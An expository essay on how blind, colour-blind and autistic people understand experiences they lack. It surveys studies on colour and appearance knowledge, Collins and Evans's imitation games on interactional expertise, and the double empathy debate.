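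Blind adults know much finer distinctions. In a study published in 2019, Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University asked blind and sighted adults to judge how close pairs of verbs were in meaning. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) describes the two groups' judgments as virtually indistinguishable, even for words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse". Both groups treated staring as intense and prolonged and peeking as brief. They also distinguished verbs for giving off light by how bright the light is and whether it comes and goes, so "flash" differs from "glow" in both respects.

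This is good evidence that blind people can interpret talk about seeing. If a blind woman hears that her brother glanced at a letter, she knows that he probably didn't read it through. She would draw a different conclusion if she heard that he had stared at it.

### Hippos with fur

Blind and sighted people agree less about what particular things look like. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals in Braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by the animals' shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each of the 435 pairs of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put both in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' figures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the groups ranked the pairs identically, and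 0 that their rankings were unrelated. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour.

The sighted participants regularly put the polar bear, the sheep and the swan in a white pile, and the pig and the flamingo in a pink one. The blind group's sorting showed no such piles. Some blind participants sorted by shape and by texture just as the sighted did, but none matched the sighted when sorting by colour.

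In another task, participants chose whether each animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur. Nearly everyone in both groups said that pigeons have feathers. But half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, and 30 per cent said that elephants do, while almost all the sighted participants chose skin for both. The blind participants seem to have reasoned that hippos and elephants are mammals and that mammals have fur. Similar reasoning worked better for sharks. More than half the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as fish generally do, while most sighted participants chose skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

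When the researchers asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, most sighted participants picked the parrot and most blind participants picked the giraffe. The blind participants apparently relied on knowing that parrots and ostriches are both birds.

Some of these differences may have little to do with appearance. The blind participants rated the animals as less familiar overall and sorted them differently by diet, which can be learned without sight. They may have had less exposure to animals, having missed the picture books and wildlife films. Later studies also find differences for animals. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2025), Hauptman, Elli, Pant and Bedny report that blind and sighted people's judgments of similarity differ more for birds, such as a crow and a dove, than for places, such as a swamp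 and a bay. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind people produced fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but about as many for things they could pick up and use.

### Why things have the colours they have

Someone can be wrong about the colour of a polar bear and still understand a great deal about colour. According to Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022), a blind participant in one experiment said that polar bears were black, and explained that this would help them absorb heat and stay warm. (Under its white fur, a polar bear does have black skin.)

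*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes an experiment from *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021). The researchers asked 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people to name common colours for 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted participants. The researchers also asked how likely two objects of the same kind were to match in colour, and the two groups gave similar answers. Both expected two strawberries to match, as well as two stop signs, whose colour serves a purpose, but thought two books were much less likely to match.

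Participants might have assumed that natural things of one kind are alike in every way, so the researchers also asked whether two people would use the object for the same purpose. On this question both groups expected more agreement about a car than about a leaf, the reverse of their earlier answers.

The researchers then invented a remote island with objects that nobody could have seen or heard of, such as green gems called "Enlies" that the islanders used for power, and yellow devices for spraying chemicals around the home. The blind group had distinguished natural things from cars and books slightly less sharply than the sighted group when the objects were real. That difference disappeared with the invented objects, presumably because the sighted participants could no longer rely on having seen them.

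When asked why things have their colours, about a third of each group said that natural things are just that way, and a similar number described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For objects like stop signs, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter said the colour made the object easier to see. The groups differed more on objects whose colour serves no purpose. One group attributed these colours to somebody's taste in 64 per cent of cases, and the other in 44 per cent.

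Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have, something sighted people seldom put into words. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helped one object do its job and was irrelevant or distracting for the other. Both groups said the fairy-tale book and the sweets would have more colours, and the difference was about the same in each group. A blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

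On average, a blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted participant's. So sight still helped. Some sighted participants said they were thinking of a book they owned.

### What can he see from there?

Blind people often need to predict what others will see, such as whether a neighbour across the road will notice a stain on a shirt. In *Intuitive Theory of Vision in Congenitally Blind and Sighted Adults*, Wang, Musz and colleagues (2024) told 20 blind and 40 sighted adults short stories in which somebody glances or stares at another person from right next to them, from across the street or from the far end of the block. Participants rated how likely the observer was to have noticed things of different sizes, from a pea-sized mole on the cheek to a T-shirt.

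The researchers fitted these ratings with a formula based on optics. The angle an object takes up in someone's view is roughly its size divided by its distance, so they modelled average visibility as a constant multiplied by powers of size and distance, with an adjustment for glancing or staring. They estimated the powers from the ratings. Visibility varied as distance to the power −0.12 for the blind group and −0.36 for sighted people matched to them in age and education. In these models, doubling the distance reduces visibility by about 8 per cent for the blind group and about 22 per cent for the matched group. The figure for a second, younger sighted group is about 16 per cent.

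All the groups knew that things are harder to see from farther away and easier to see when they are larger or looked at for longer. But the blind participants gave less weight to distance and size, and they rated things as more visible overall. Careless answers are unlikely to explain this, because they would also have weakened the effect of glancing or staring, and the groups did not differ there. Wang and colleagues suggest that language is good at conveying that distant things are hard to see but poor at conveying how hard. A blind man would therefore be right that his neighbour is less likely to notice the stain from across the road, but he would probably worry about it more than he needed to.

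### Where the knowledge comes from

Blind people must have learned most of this from what other people say, and psychologists disagree about how. Blind people might remember descriptions, as Locke's blind man remembers that marigolds are yellow. Or they might learn that ostriches are birds and that birds have feathers, and infer that ostriches have feathers. Kim, Elli and Bedny reasoned that if blind people relied mainly on descriptions, the blind and sighted groups would agree most about whatever is easiest to describe.

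They measured ease of description by asking sighted participants to label their piles of cards. For each animal, they calculated the chance that two words drawn at random from everyone's labels would be the same. If 15 of 20 people label the flamingo's pile "pink" and five label it "red", the chance is (15 × 14 + 5 × 4)/(20 × 19), or about 0.61. The average was 0.47 for colour, 0.17 for texture and 0.11 for shape. Colour was therefore by far the easiest to describe, yet the two groups agreed about it least. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. This works well for shape, because animals of similar kinds tend to have similar shapes, but badly for colour, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

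The argument has a gap, because people may find a colour easy to name but rarely mention it. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) analysed film subtitles and argued that sighted people's language gives blind people little help with the typical colours of animals. This seems plausible, since we have little reason to tell one another that sheep are white, though we do talk about black sheep. If so, blind people may get animal colours wrong because people rarely describe them, and description could still be how they learn much else. Hauptman and colleagues point out that most blind people know that American school buses are yellow. They could have learned that only by being told.

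Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, proposed that blind people could also learn about appearance from patterns in how words are used. A computer model can represent each word by the words that tend to occur near it. "Crow" and "raven" then have similar representations because they appear in similar sentences, even if no sentence says that the birds look alike. A blind listener might pick up such patterns without remembering any description or reasoning about kinds of animal. Kim, Elli and Bedny replied that inference is key to learning appearance from language, for such models as well as for people.

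The two sides are closer than this suggests, because a child may use both patterns in speech and inference. She may notice from how people talk that ostriches belong with birds, and then infer that they have feathers. The two sides still disagree about whether blind people also have an idea of why things look as they do, and use it to work out the appearance of things they haven't heard described.

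The blind participants' estimates can't show by themselves how the participants reached them, even for the invented objects on the island. Nobody had ever used the word "Enly" in a sentence about colour, but the experimenters described the objects in ordinary words, and a good enough learner of patterns might generalise from "gem". When Hauptman and colleagues put their questions about colourfulness to a text-only version of GPT-4, a language model, it too gave more colours to objects that benefit from them. They leave open whether the model has anything like a causal understanding or draws on a vast memory for text. The participants' explanations are better evidence, although people sometimes explain a judgment by reasons they thought of afterwards. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny says that conversation is better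 at conveying a deep understanding of colour than arbitrary facts about it. The banana example supports at least that comparison.

### What the tests could miss

Blind people can interpret talk about colour and sight about as well as sighted people can, and they can predict much of what sighted people will notice. None of these experiments tests whether sighted people's reactions make sense to them. A blind father may know that bright pictures please his daughter and choose her books accordingly, without being able to imagine a picture pleasing him. Her pleasure may also make perfect sense to him because he remembers loving a musical box.

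A person's score in these experiments doesn't show whether they grasp the experience of seeing. Mary could pass every test before leaving her room. She would sort the flamingo with the pig and estimate what a man can see from across the street more accurately than we would, but if Jackson and Lewis are right, she still wouldn't know what it is like to see pink. Conversely, a sighted woman who had never heard of flamingos would put the card in the wrong pile, even though she knows what pink looks like.

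A subtler test might look at how people use what they know about colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes a 2007 experiment in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Colour may mean less to someone who has never seen it, or it may just be less useful to her. A blind shopper can't use colour to find the lemons, so she would have little reason to sort by it even if she somehow knew how yellow looks.

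People blind from an early age share even a colour association that seems to depend on having seen the colours. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that they tend to judge red heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

Lewis's account suggests testing whether people can recognise a colour by sight. Suppose surgeons gave a blind adult working eyes, and a psychologist then showed her a red card and a green one and asked which was red. Her answer might not show whether she had already known what red was like. She could fail even if she had known, because her brain might not yet be able to use the new signals. If she chose correctly, she might have done it as Dennett's Mary does, by noticing that one card struck her as warm or alarming and remembering what people say about red.

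## Imitation games: talking like someone whose experience one lacks

Blind people learn most of what they know about sight from talking to people who can see. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the British sociologist Harry Collins argued for some twenty-five years about how much anyone can learn this way. Dreyfus thought that people understand an activity by taking part in it with their bodies, while Collins thought that long conversation with those who take part could be enough. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans later tested this with a game in which people pretend, in writing, to be something they are not.

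### Chairs and a lion cub

In his 1967 paper "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent", Dreyfus argued, for example, that we have the concept of a chair because our knees bend in a certain way and because we do things like writing and giving lectures. He thought this explained Wittgenstein's remark about the talking lion, since a creature with a lion's body and daily life would not share such concepts with us.

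Collins accepted this about lions as a group but not about every individual lion. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, quote a 1996 review in which Collins argued that a group's language reflects the bodies and circumstances of most of its members, and that an individual with a different body can learn it from them. If a lion cub had the capacity for conversation, he wrote, people could bring it up among themselves, and it would learn to recognise chairs as it learned to talk, "in spite of its funny legs". In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), he accepts that a language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it but rejects the claim that each speaker needs such a body.

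The cub could fetch a chair for a visitor, tell a stool from a low table, and know that the oldest guest should have the only seat, but it would never have sunk into an armchair after a long walk. Dreyfus could say that it therefore has only part of the concept. But a child who has never been able to walk hasn't either, and nobody thinks she fails to understand the word "armchair".

### Madeleine

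The AI researcher Douglas Lenat argued against Dreyfus using a real case, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in a 1985 book and called Madeleine. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth, used a wheelchair and couldn't perform simple tasks for herself, but according to Sacks she spoke with complete fluency. Lenat attributed this to her conversations with the people around her, and Collins sided with him. Collins still denied that computers could be intelligent, because he thought nobody could bring them up in a society.

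Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back. She presumably knew what it was to face someone, to move forwards and to have something behind her, and she could extrapolate from this to things she had never done. Selinger and Mix likewise argue in *On interactional expertise* (2004) that Collins misunderstands embodiment. Collins answered that the interesting question was how, and how much, people can extrapolate from a very limited body.

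The reply gives up a good deal of Dreyfus's position. If having a front and a back is enough for Madeleine to understand what people do with chairs, she doesn't have to do it herself, and the dispute is then about how much bodily experience a person needs to start from. Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former student of Collins who had also spent a year working with Dreyfus, later argued with his co-author F. P. A. Lima that Madeleine had a great deal of this experience. Others fed, washed and carried her, and she could be hungry, complain about a bad day and give her opinion of other people's lives. *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) accepts all this and asks where her opinions of other people's lives came from, if not from conversation.

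Madeleine is weak evidence for either side. Sacks was writing for another purpose, and Collins and Evans themselves call his account an unreliable source for theirs. He reported that she was fluent, but fluent people, such as the blind people who thought that hippos have fur, can still make mistakes that only a careful test would reveal.

### Interactional expertise

Collins had meanwhile become an example of his own theory. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from violent events such as black hole collisions. He couldn't do their work, but he came to talk physics with them much as they talked to one another. He called this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the talk of a practice, gained through long conversation with those who practise it. People who can also do the work have what he and Evans call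 contributory expertise.

An argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, gives an idea of how well he could discuss the physics. Barish said that a prototype with arms 40 metres long was already quiet enough, and that the full-sized detector would gain the remaining sensitivity from having arms a hundred times longer. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which increases the amount of laser light in the detector. It hadn't, although the full-sized detector would need to. When Collins asked whether there could be noise that depended on this arrangement, Barish said "Of course," but he thought dealing with it would be dull engineering, not unknown physics. Collins had found a relevant objection without being able to build or analyse a detector. He later accepted that his opinion had no practical consequences, since Barish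 was the one who had to decide.

Collins thought that reading about physics would not have been enough, because much of what experts know never gets into print. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his claimed detections of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. The specialists ignored it, but only someone who knew them would have known that. An outsider who found the paper in the library might have thought it important.

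Collins and Evans also think that societies depend on this kind of expertise. A physicist who designs mirrors has to coordinate with one who analyses data, and neither can do the other's job. Much like Collins, each can discuss most of the field without being able to do the work. Collins and Evans argue that specialists could hardly work together if understanding a practice required doing it. But physicists share years of training, so their success doesn't show how much someone with no training in physics could learn.

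Collins and Evans's boldest claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that in principle a person with only interactional expertise in a domain can become so fluent in its language that nobody could distinguish her from a full contributory expert "in any test involving language alone". The hypothesis covers only her ability to interpret what people say and predict what they would say next, not whether she could do what the expert does or would know what doing it is like. Collins and Evans sometimes put it more grandly, though, as the claim that a person can *fully* understand the world through language.

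### How the game works

To test whether someone has interactional expertise, Collins and Evans adapted the imitation game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a test for machines. Three players sit apart and communicate by typed messages.

Suppose the researchers want to know whether blind people can pass as sighted. A sighted person acts as judge. She makes up a question, such as "How would you recognise a friend across a crowded station?", and sends it to two people she can't see. One is sighted and answers naturally. The other, the pretender, is blind and answers as he thinks a sighted person would. The judge compares the answers before asking another question, and usually asks six to eight in all. She then says which player she thinks is the pretender, why, and how confident she is.

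The researchers also run the game the other way round, with a blind judge questioning a blind person and a sighted person who is pretending to be blind. They call this the identify condition, because they expect the judge to identify the pretender. They call the first version the chance condition, because they expect the judge to do no better than guess.

### Colour, pitch and tennis

*Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes the first games, which involved colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch, who can name a musical note on hearing it. Colour-blind people have spent their lives hearing others talk about colour, and people with perfect pitch have spent theirs among people who lack it. Most people with ordinary colour vision or ordinary hearing know much less about these minorities. As expected, judges couldn't distinguish players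 who were well socialised in a group's talk from its real members, but they could pick out those who weren't. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) also reports that people couldn't tell from talk about colour which speaker was colour-blind.

A colour-blind pretender has to talk about an experience he lacks, whereas a pretender with perfect pitch has to hide an ability the judge lacks, perhaps by remembering not to name the notes of everyday sounds. Both belong to a minority and live among the people they are imitating, which supports Collins's explanation in terms of social contact. But the pretender with perfect pitch isn't missing a sense, so his success is weak evidence about whether talk can make up for a missing one.

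In 2007 Collins and Evans tried the game with blind people. They expected the strong interactional hypothesis to fail, but it didn't. One sighted judge asked how accurately a person can see where a tennis ball lands, and whether anyone could tell a ball that touched the line from one that was a millimetre out. The blind pretender answered that players often can't judge this well because they aren't usually level with the line, and that even a line judge probably couldn't see a one-millimetre difference.

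It is a good answer, and a sighted person might have given a worse one. But the pretender could have worked it out from the size of a millimetre and what people say about disputed line calls. The players had also not been blind from birth. They were registered blind in the first years of their lives, and the judges had instructions to ask only about adult life. Collins and Evans point out that the pretender would not have come across tennis or millimetres while he could see. But he would have seen balls, lines and things going out of sight, and anyone who agrees with Dreyfus and Selinger will say he extrapolated from those.

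### Why blind people do better

In these games, blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. Collins and Evans attribute the difference to blind people's lifelong immersion in the talk of sighted people. Blind people hear the sighted describe what they see at home, at work and on the radio, whereas a sighted person may go for years without talking to a blind person about, for example, how she finds the right bus.

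Blind people were better at imitating sighted people than sighted people were at imitating them, even though someone blind from birth has no way of trying out sight. A sighted man can shut his eyes and try to cross his kitchen, which gives him some idea of what it is like not to see. The result suggests that years of conversation with people help someone imitate them more than a few minutes of simulating their experience.

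The judges may also have contributed to the difference. Ribeiro and Lima argue that judges from a minority ask better questions because they know what the majority gets wrong. In their example, people with ordinary colour vision wrongly believe that colour-blind people read traffic lights by the lamps' position. A colour-blind judge knows about this mistake, so he can ask about traffic lights and wait for a pretender to give the popular answer. A judge with ordinary vision has never had to notice what she takes for granted about colour, so she may ask something anybody could answer. Collins and Evans now accept that the judge affects the result. They reply that the colour-blind judge's knowledge of the majority is itself interactional expertise, and that even a badly questioned pretender must still give plausible answers. They are right, but giving plausible answers to easy questions falls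 far short of passing any test that can be set in language.

Immersion also doesn't always succeed. Men and women generally live among one another, and when Collins first ran games about gender in the late 1980s, he couldn't find the difference he was looking for. According to Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016), a European grant of more than two million euros later supported a large programme of games across several countries. Collins and Evans report that, with the improved method, judges of both sexes identified pretenders more often than they would have by guessing. They suggest that men and women are immersed in each other's talk for life, but less deeply than blind people are in the talk of the sighted. That may be right, but unless researchers measure immersion separately, they could always explain a failure by saying the immersion was too shallow. Collins and Evans recognise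 this problem. They say researchers could refute their hypothesis only by showing that those who failed had a real opportunity to become as fluent as possible, and confirm it only by showing that those who passed had learned from talk alone.

### A sociologist among physicists

Collins has also played the pretender. According to *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a news agency's summary of a report in *Nature*, an expert in gravitational waves set seven questions, and Collins and a physicist in the field both answered them. Nine other researchers in the field read the two sets of answers. Seven couldn't decide which came from the physicist, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

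Other reports from the time give a different count. In Rivelles (2006), *Another hoax in physics?*, a physicist's blog post, seven of the nine judges chose Collins, one chose the physicist and one was undecided. OpenScience's *Scientific Expert or Not. Does it matter?* also has seven choosing Collins. On either count, the judges failed to pick out the physicist. If seven were undecided, the two sets of answers looked much alike to them, but if seven chose Collins, they probably saw a difference and thought his answers sounded more like a physicist's. Eight judges deciding by coin toss would choose him seven or more times in only about one trial in 28.

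The questions were not trivial. They included whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive to waves from every part of the sky, and whether a radio wave could imitate a gravitational wave in a detector whose end mirrors carried opposite electric charges. A comment on the OpenScience post, signed "Harry" and apparently by Collins, says that trained scientists from outside the field couldn't pass the test, which would mean that general scientific knowledge was not enough. Rivelles adds that a second panel of eight, mostly from the humanities, did better than the physicists, with five choosing the physicist, two choosing Collins and one undecided. But if the seven who made a choice had been guessing, they would have had more than a one-in-five chance of doing at least that well.

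The rules helped Collins, however. The questioner could not set mathematical problems or ask personal questions, such as who had supervised the player's doctorate. The researchers edited the answers to remove obvious stylistic differences, and the judges had to consider only the substance. The ban on personal questions seems reasonable, since any impostor would fail them and they don't test understanding of physics. The ban on mathematics is harder to defend. Collins and Evans argue that physicists rarely calculate when they talk in meetings or assess grant proposals, and that many of them hardly need mathematics at all. When the reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, the physicist replied that of course mathematics was central to his work. An equation in a written answer is surely part of the language of physics, so Collins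 passed a more limited test than the strong interactional hypothesis describes.

Ribeiro and Lima also object that Collins didn't learn from talk alone, since he spent years visiting detectors. Collins and Evans reply that at most sites he saw little more than a tourist would, and they give an example of talk conveying technical understanding. At a detector in Tokyo, a physicist told Collins that stray light bouncing off the inside of a tube was not causing the machine's unexplained noise, because shaking the tube didn't affect the output. Collins later repeated this to Gary Sanders, the project manager of LIGO, who had thought stray light was to blame, and Sanders changed his mind. Both men could see why the test mattered without having shaken the tube themselves. But Sanders was already running a similar machine, so the example shows only how much a sentence can convey to someone who knows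 the field, and Collins and Evans need to show more than that.

### Crossing the street

In the original game, some judges ask harder questions than others. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) removed this difference in *The Modified Imitation Game* by giving every speaker the same task. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a road at a junction with traffic lights and to say aloud what they would be thinking, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Seven of the blind speakers had been blind from birth and one since the age of three, though all eight could perceive at least some light.

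The speakers who really were blind gave details that outsiders would be unlikely to think of. One explained that cars going straight in the nearest lane protect her from cars turning left, and that once she and her guide dog have started across, they keep going even if the light changes. A sighted person pretending to be blind talked about listening to the traffic and waiting for the beeps. When the woman with the guide dog pretended to be sighted, she said she would watch the walk sign and make eye contact with a driver turning right.

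The researchers transcribed the 32 descriptions and showed them, one at a time, to 46 blind people, 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, and 136 other sighted people who said they didn't often mix with blind people. The judges had to say whether each description was genuine.

A simple count of correct answers would mix up two things, how well judges can tell the descriptions apart and how willing they are to say "genuine". A judge who said it every time would recognise every genuine description and be fooled by every false one. Arsal and colleagues therefore measured sensitivity, written *d*′ and pronounced "d prime". The formula is

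*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate).

The hit rate is the proportion of genuine descriptions that judges accept, and the false alarm rate is the proportion of imitations they accept. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.83) is about 0.95. A *d*′ of zero means the judges can't tell genuine descriptions from imitations.

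The researchers' statistical model implies that blind judges accepted about 83 per cent of the genuine blind descriptions and 50 per cent of those by sighted pretenders. Their *d*′, the difference between the z-scores of these two rates, was therefore about 0.94. On the usual assumptions, a judge with that score who saw a genuine description and an imitation side by side, as in the original game, would choose correctly about three times in four. The table gives the *d*′ for each kind of judge.

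| Judges | Sighted people pretending to be blind | Blind people pretending to be sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sighted specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Sighted people failed to pass as blind, as expected. Blind judges were the best at catching them, and reliably better than sighted judges who had little contact with blind people. The specialists scored in between, but not far enough above the other sighted judges to rule out chance.

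Arsal and colleagues had also expected blind people to pass as sighted, but they did not. Sighted judges accepted about 72 per cent of the genuine sighted descriptions but only 46 per cent of those by blind pretenders. These judges scored 0.67, lower than the 0.94 blind judges scored against sighted pretenders, so the difference is in the same direction as in Collins and Evans's games. But the margins of error overlap, and both groups of judges caught the pretenders.

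Blind judges were the only ones who did no better than chance at spotting blind people pretending to be sighted. Perhaps the judges and the pretenders had similar ideas of how sighted people cross a road, so the judges didn't notice what was wrong with the imitation. The judges may also have had a modest ability to tell, since the margin of error extends up to 0.57.

Some of these scores may reflect things other than knowledge of blindness or sight. The genuine blind descriptions averaged 338 words and the sighted imitations 184, so a judge could have done quite well by preferring the longer ones. Length can't explain why blind judges did better than sighted ones, since both groups could notice it equally easily. It also gave judges little help in spotting the blind pretenders, whose descriptions were nearly as long as the genuine sighted ones. Age could have mattered there, because the sighted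 speakers were mostly students and averaged 27, while the blind speakers averaged 47. The sighted judges who weren't specialists were also students, averaging 21, and they may have recognised how people like themselves talk. The blind speakers always gave their genuine description first and the sighted speakers always gave theirs second, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the two groups differently.

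Arsal and colleagues suggest that blind people may have failed because they have never had the experience of seeing, as Dreyfus would expect. Their design can't distinguish this explanation from Ribeiro and Lima's. In the original game, sighted judges had to think of a revealing question themselves. In the new game, the researchers supplied one, and the blind pretenders' advantage shrank. Judges in the new game also couldn't follow up a suspicious answer, which is a disadvantage in a test of fluency. A real conversation would probably have exposed more pretenders.

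In Collins and Evans's earlier games, the same person might play the genuine member in one round and the judge in another, so she could learn from the first round what to look for in the second. Collins and Evans nevertheless analysed the rounds as if they were independent, which makes a result look more certain than it is. Arsal and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the judges only one role.

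### Second thoughts about birth

Collins and Evans have since said, in a footnote to their 2015 paper, that the strong interactional hypothesis needs modifying because some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops. If so, an adult who has never seen may be unable to learn some things from conversation that a person who saw for two or three years can. This would fit the success of their blind players, who had seen as small children, and the failure of those in the street-crossing study, most of whom had been blind from birth. But the two experiments differed in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

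Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, still holds that, in the right circumstances, a competent person from any human group can understand any other group's culture without taking part in its practices. But he now sees barriers between species and says he has to reconsider what he wrote about Madeleine and the lion cub. The cub was the more doubtful case, because Collins had argued that its legs needn't stop it from learning about chairs but had simply assumed that its brain was capable of conversation.

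## Does being alike help people read one another?

Autistic people are a difficult case for Collins's view that any human group can come to understand any other. Most autistic people grow up among non-autistic people, and many speak the same language fluently, yet the two groups often misread each other. Clinicians diagnose autism from lasting differences in social communication and from traits such as repetitive movements, intense interests and unusual sensitivity to noise or light.

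For a long time, most psychologists thought the misreading happened because autistic people lack an ability. In a 1985 experiment, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith showed children a doll called Sally, who puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, another doll moves the marble to a box. The experimenters asked where Sally would look for the marble when she came back. Most of the non-autistic children pointed to the basket, but 16 of the 20 autistic children pointed to the box. The researchers concluded that autistic children have trouble attributing beliefs to other people. Critics have since objected that a child may fail for other reasons, such as not following the question.

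### Misunderstanding in both directions

Milton (2012), an autistic sociologist, argued in *On the Ontological Status of Autism* that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, which he called the double empathy problem. When two people experience the world very differently, each has trouble understanding the other, so he thinks it is a mistake to attribute the problem to only one of them. Non-autistic people credit themselves with empathy, but he says their guesses about autistic people's feelings are often wildly inaccurate, and they may persist in them even when the autistic person objects.

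A teacher might see a boy staring at the floor while she explains a sum and think he is bored, when looking at the floor helps him listen. The boy might hear her raise her voice over the noise in the corridor and think she is angry with him. Both have made the same kind of mistake, but the school will probably give only the boy lessons in reading faces.

Milton thinks the two sides' positions differ somewhat, because a breakdown like this is unusual for the teacher but happens to the boy every day. He suggests that many autistic people know more about non-autistic society than non-autistic people know about them, because they have to get by in it. Collins and Evans gave a similar explanation for why blind people are better at passing as sighted than sighted people are at passing as blind. *More on the ontological status of autism and double empathy* (2014) draws on Wittgenstein to suggest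 how autistic people might learn this. Non-autistic people's states of mind have public signs, and many autistic people eventually come to understand other minds through these. Someone could learn, for example, that short answers and folded arms usually mean annoyance, even if she never sees annoyance at a glance.

Milton's paper on the double empathy problem contains no measurements. Lucy Livingston and colleagues complained in 2024 that researchers had defined the problem poorly and confused it with several different ideas. The word "empathy" covers both judging feelings accurately and having rapport, and an experiment may find an effect on one without the other. Two people might, for example, misjudge each other's feelings and still enjoy each other's company.

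### Martians and islanders

The philosopher Ian Hacking was interested in how often autistic and non-autistic people both talk about aliens. In *Humans, aliens & autism* (2009), he recalls that Temple Grandin, who is autistic, told Oliver Sacks that she felt much of the time like an anthropologist on Mars. Non-autistic people sometimes describe a severely autistic relative as an alien. Hacking said he didn't regard autistic people that way, but he hoped the comparison would reveal something about human beings that is too obvious for us to notice.

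According to Dinishak (2021), in *Autistic autobiography and hermeneutical injustice*, Hacking found it important that Grandin compared herself to an anthropologist on Mars and not in Papua New Guinea. The first Europeans in New Guinea found the customs very strange, but they and the inhabitants were soon talking to one another and taking advantage of one another. Hacking thought this was possible because each side could simply see much of what the other was doing and feeling. For example, people can see that a man stretching out his hand towards a yam wants it, without having to work it out. Hacking called such cases "Köhler's phenomena", after the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, and described them as the bedrock for a shared form of life.

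Hacking believed that this bedrock is missing between autistic and non-autistic people. An autistic child may not see that someone is in a bad mood, and most people can't see what a severely autistic person feels, wants or is even trying to do. If he is right, a non-autistic parent may be worse placed to understand their autistic child than Evans-Pritchard was to understand the Azande. Evans-Pritchard could at least see that a man pouring liquid into a fowl was doing it on purpose.

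But people can learn to see things they once had to work out. A medical student puzzles over an X-ray in which a radiologist sees the fracture at once. Dinishak suggests that autistic people's descriptions of their own lives could train other people's perception, whereas Hacking expected such descriptions to help only with inference. She quotes the autistic writer Julia Bascom, whose flapping hands can mean anything from "slow down" to "this menu feels nice". Most people see only the flapping, but Bascom mentions someone called Terra who reads her hands better than her face. So at least some of the bedrock may depend on practice.

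The philosopher Victoria McGeer, in *The thought and talk of individuals with autism* (2009), agrees that autistic people's accounts of themselves give others insight into what being autistic is like, and that this changes how people treat them. She also uses Hacking's symmetry to argue against the theory that autistic people lack a working capacity to read minds. If that were the only problem, non-autistic people should be able to read autistic people well.

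Cull (2014), in *Can the 'Theory of Mind' Hypothesis Survive*, objected that McGeer cited no experiment to show that non-autistic people can't see feelings in autistic people. Non-autistic people readily see a drama between friends in a film of moving triangles, which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in the 1940s. It would be odd if they saw feelings in triangles but none in an autistic person. This is a good objection to the claim that non-autistic people see nothing, but the teacher in my example saw boredom in the boy and was wrong. Cull sets aside the question of accuracy, which is the one that matters for Milton's purposes.

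### A different form of life?

Chapman (2019), in *Autism as a Form of Life*, proposes that autistic people have a different form of life, whereas other Wittgensteinians have thought that they have difficulty entering the human one. On this account, some typical features of autism come from growing up as a minority within somebody else's form of life. A liking for strict rules, for example, may be a reaction to anxiety about matters that everyone else takes for granted.

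In a lecture, *The Autistic Mind*, Chapman (2018) described a girl who got into trouble for not thanking her hosts for her food. She had still been worrying about whether soup counted as food. Chapman also argued that autistic people, who often baffle others and are baffled by them, can come to understand one another. They have begun to develop their own customs, such as waving instead of clapping at the end of a talk.

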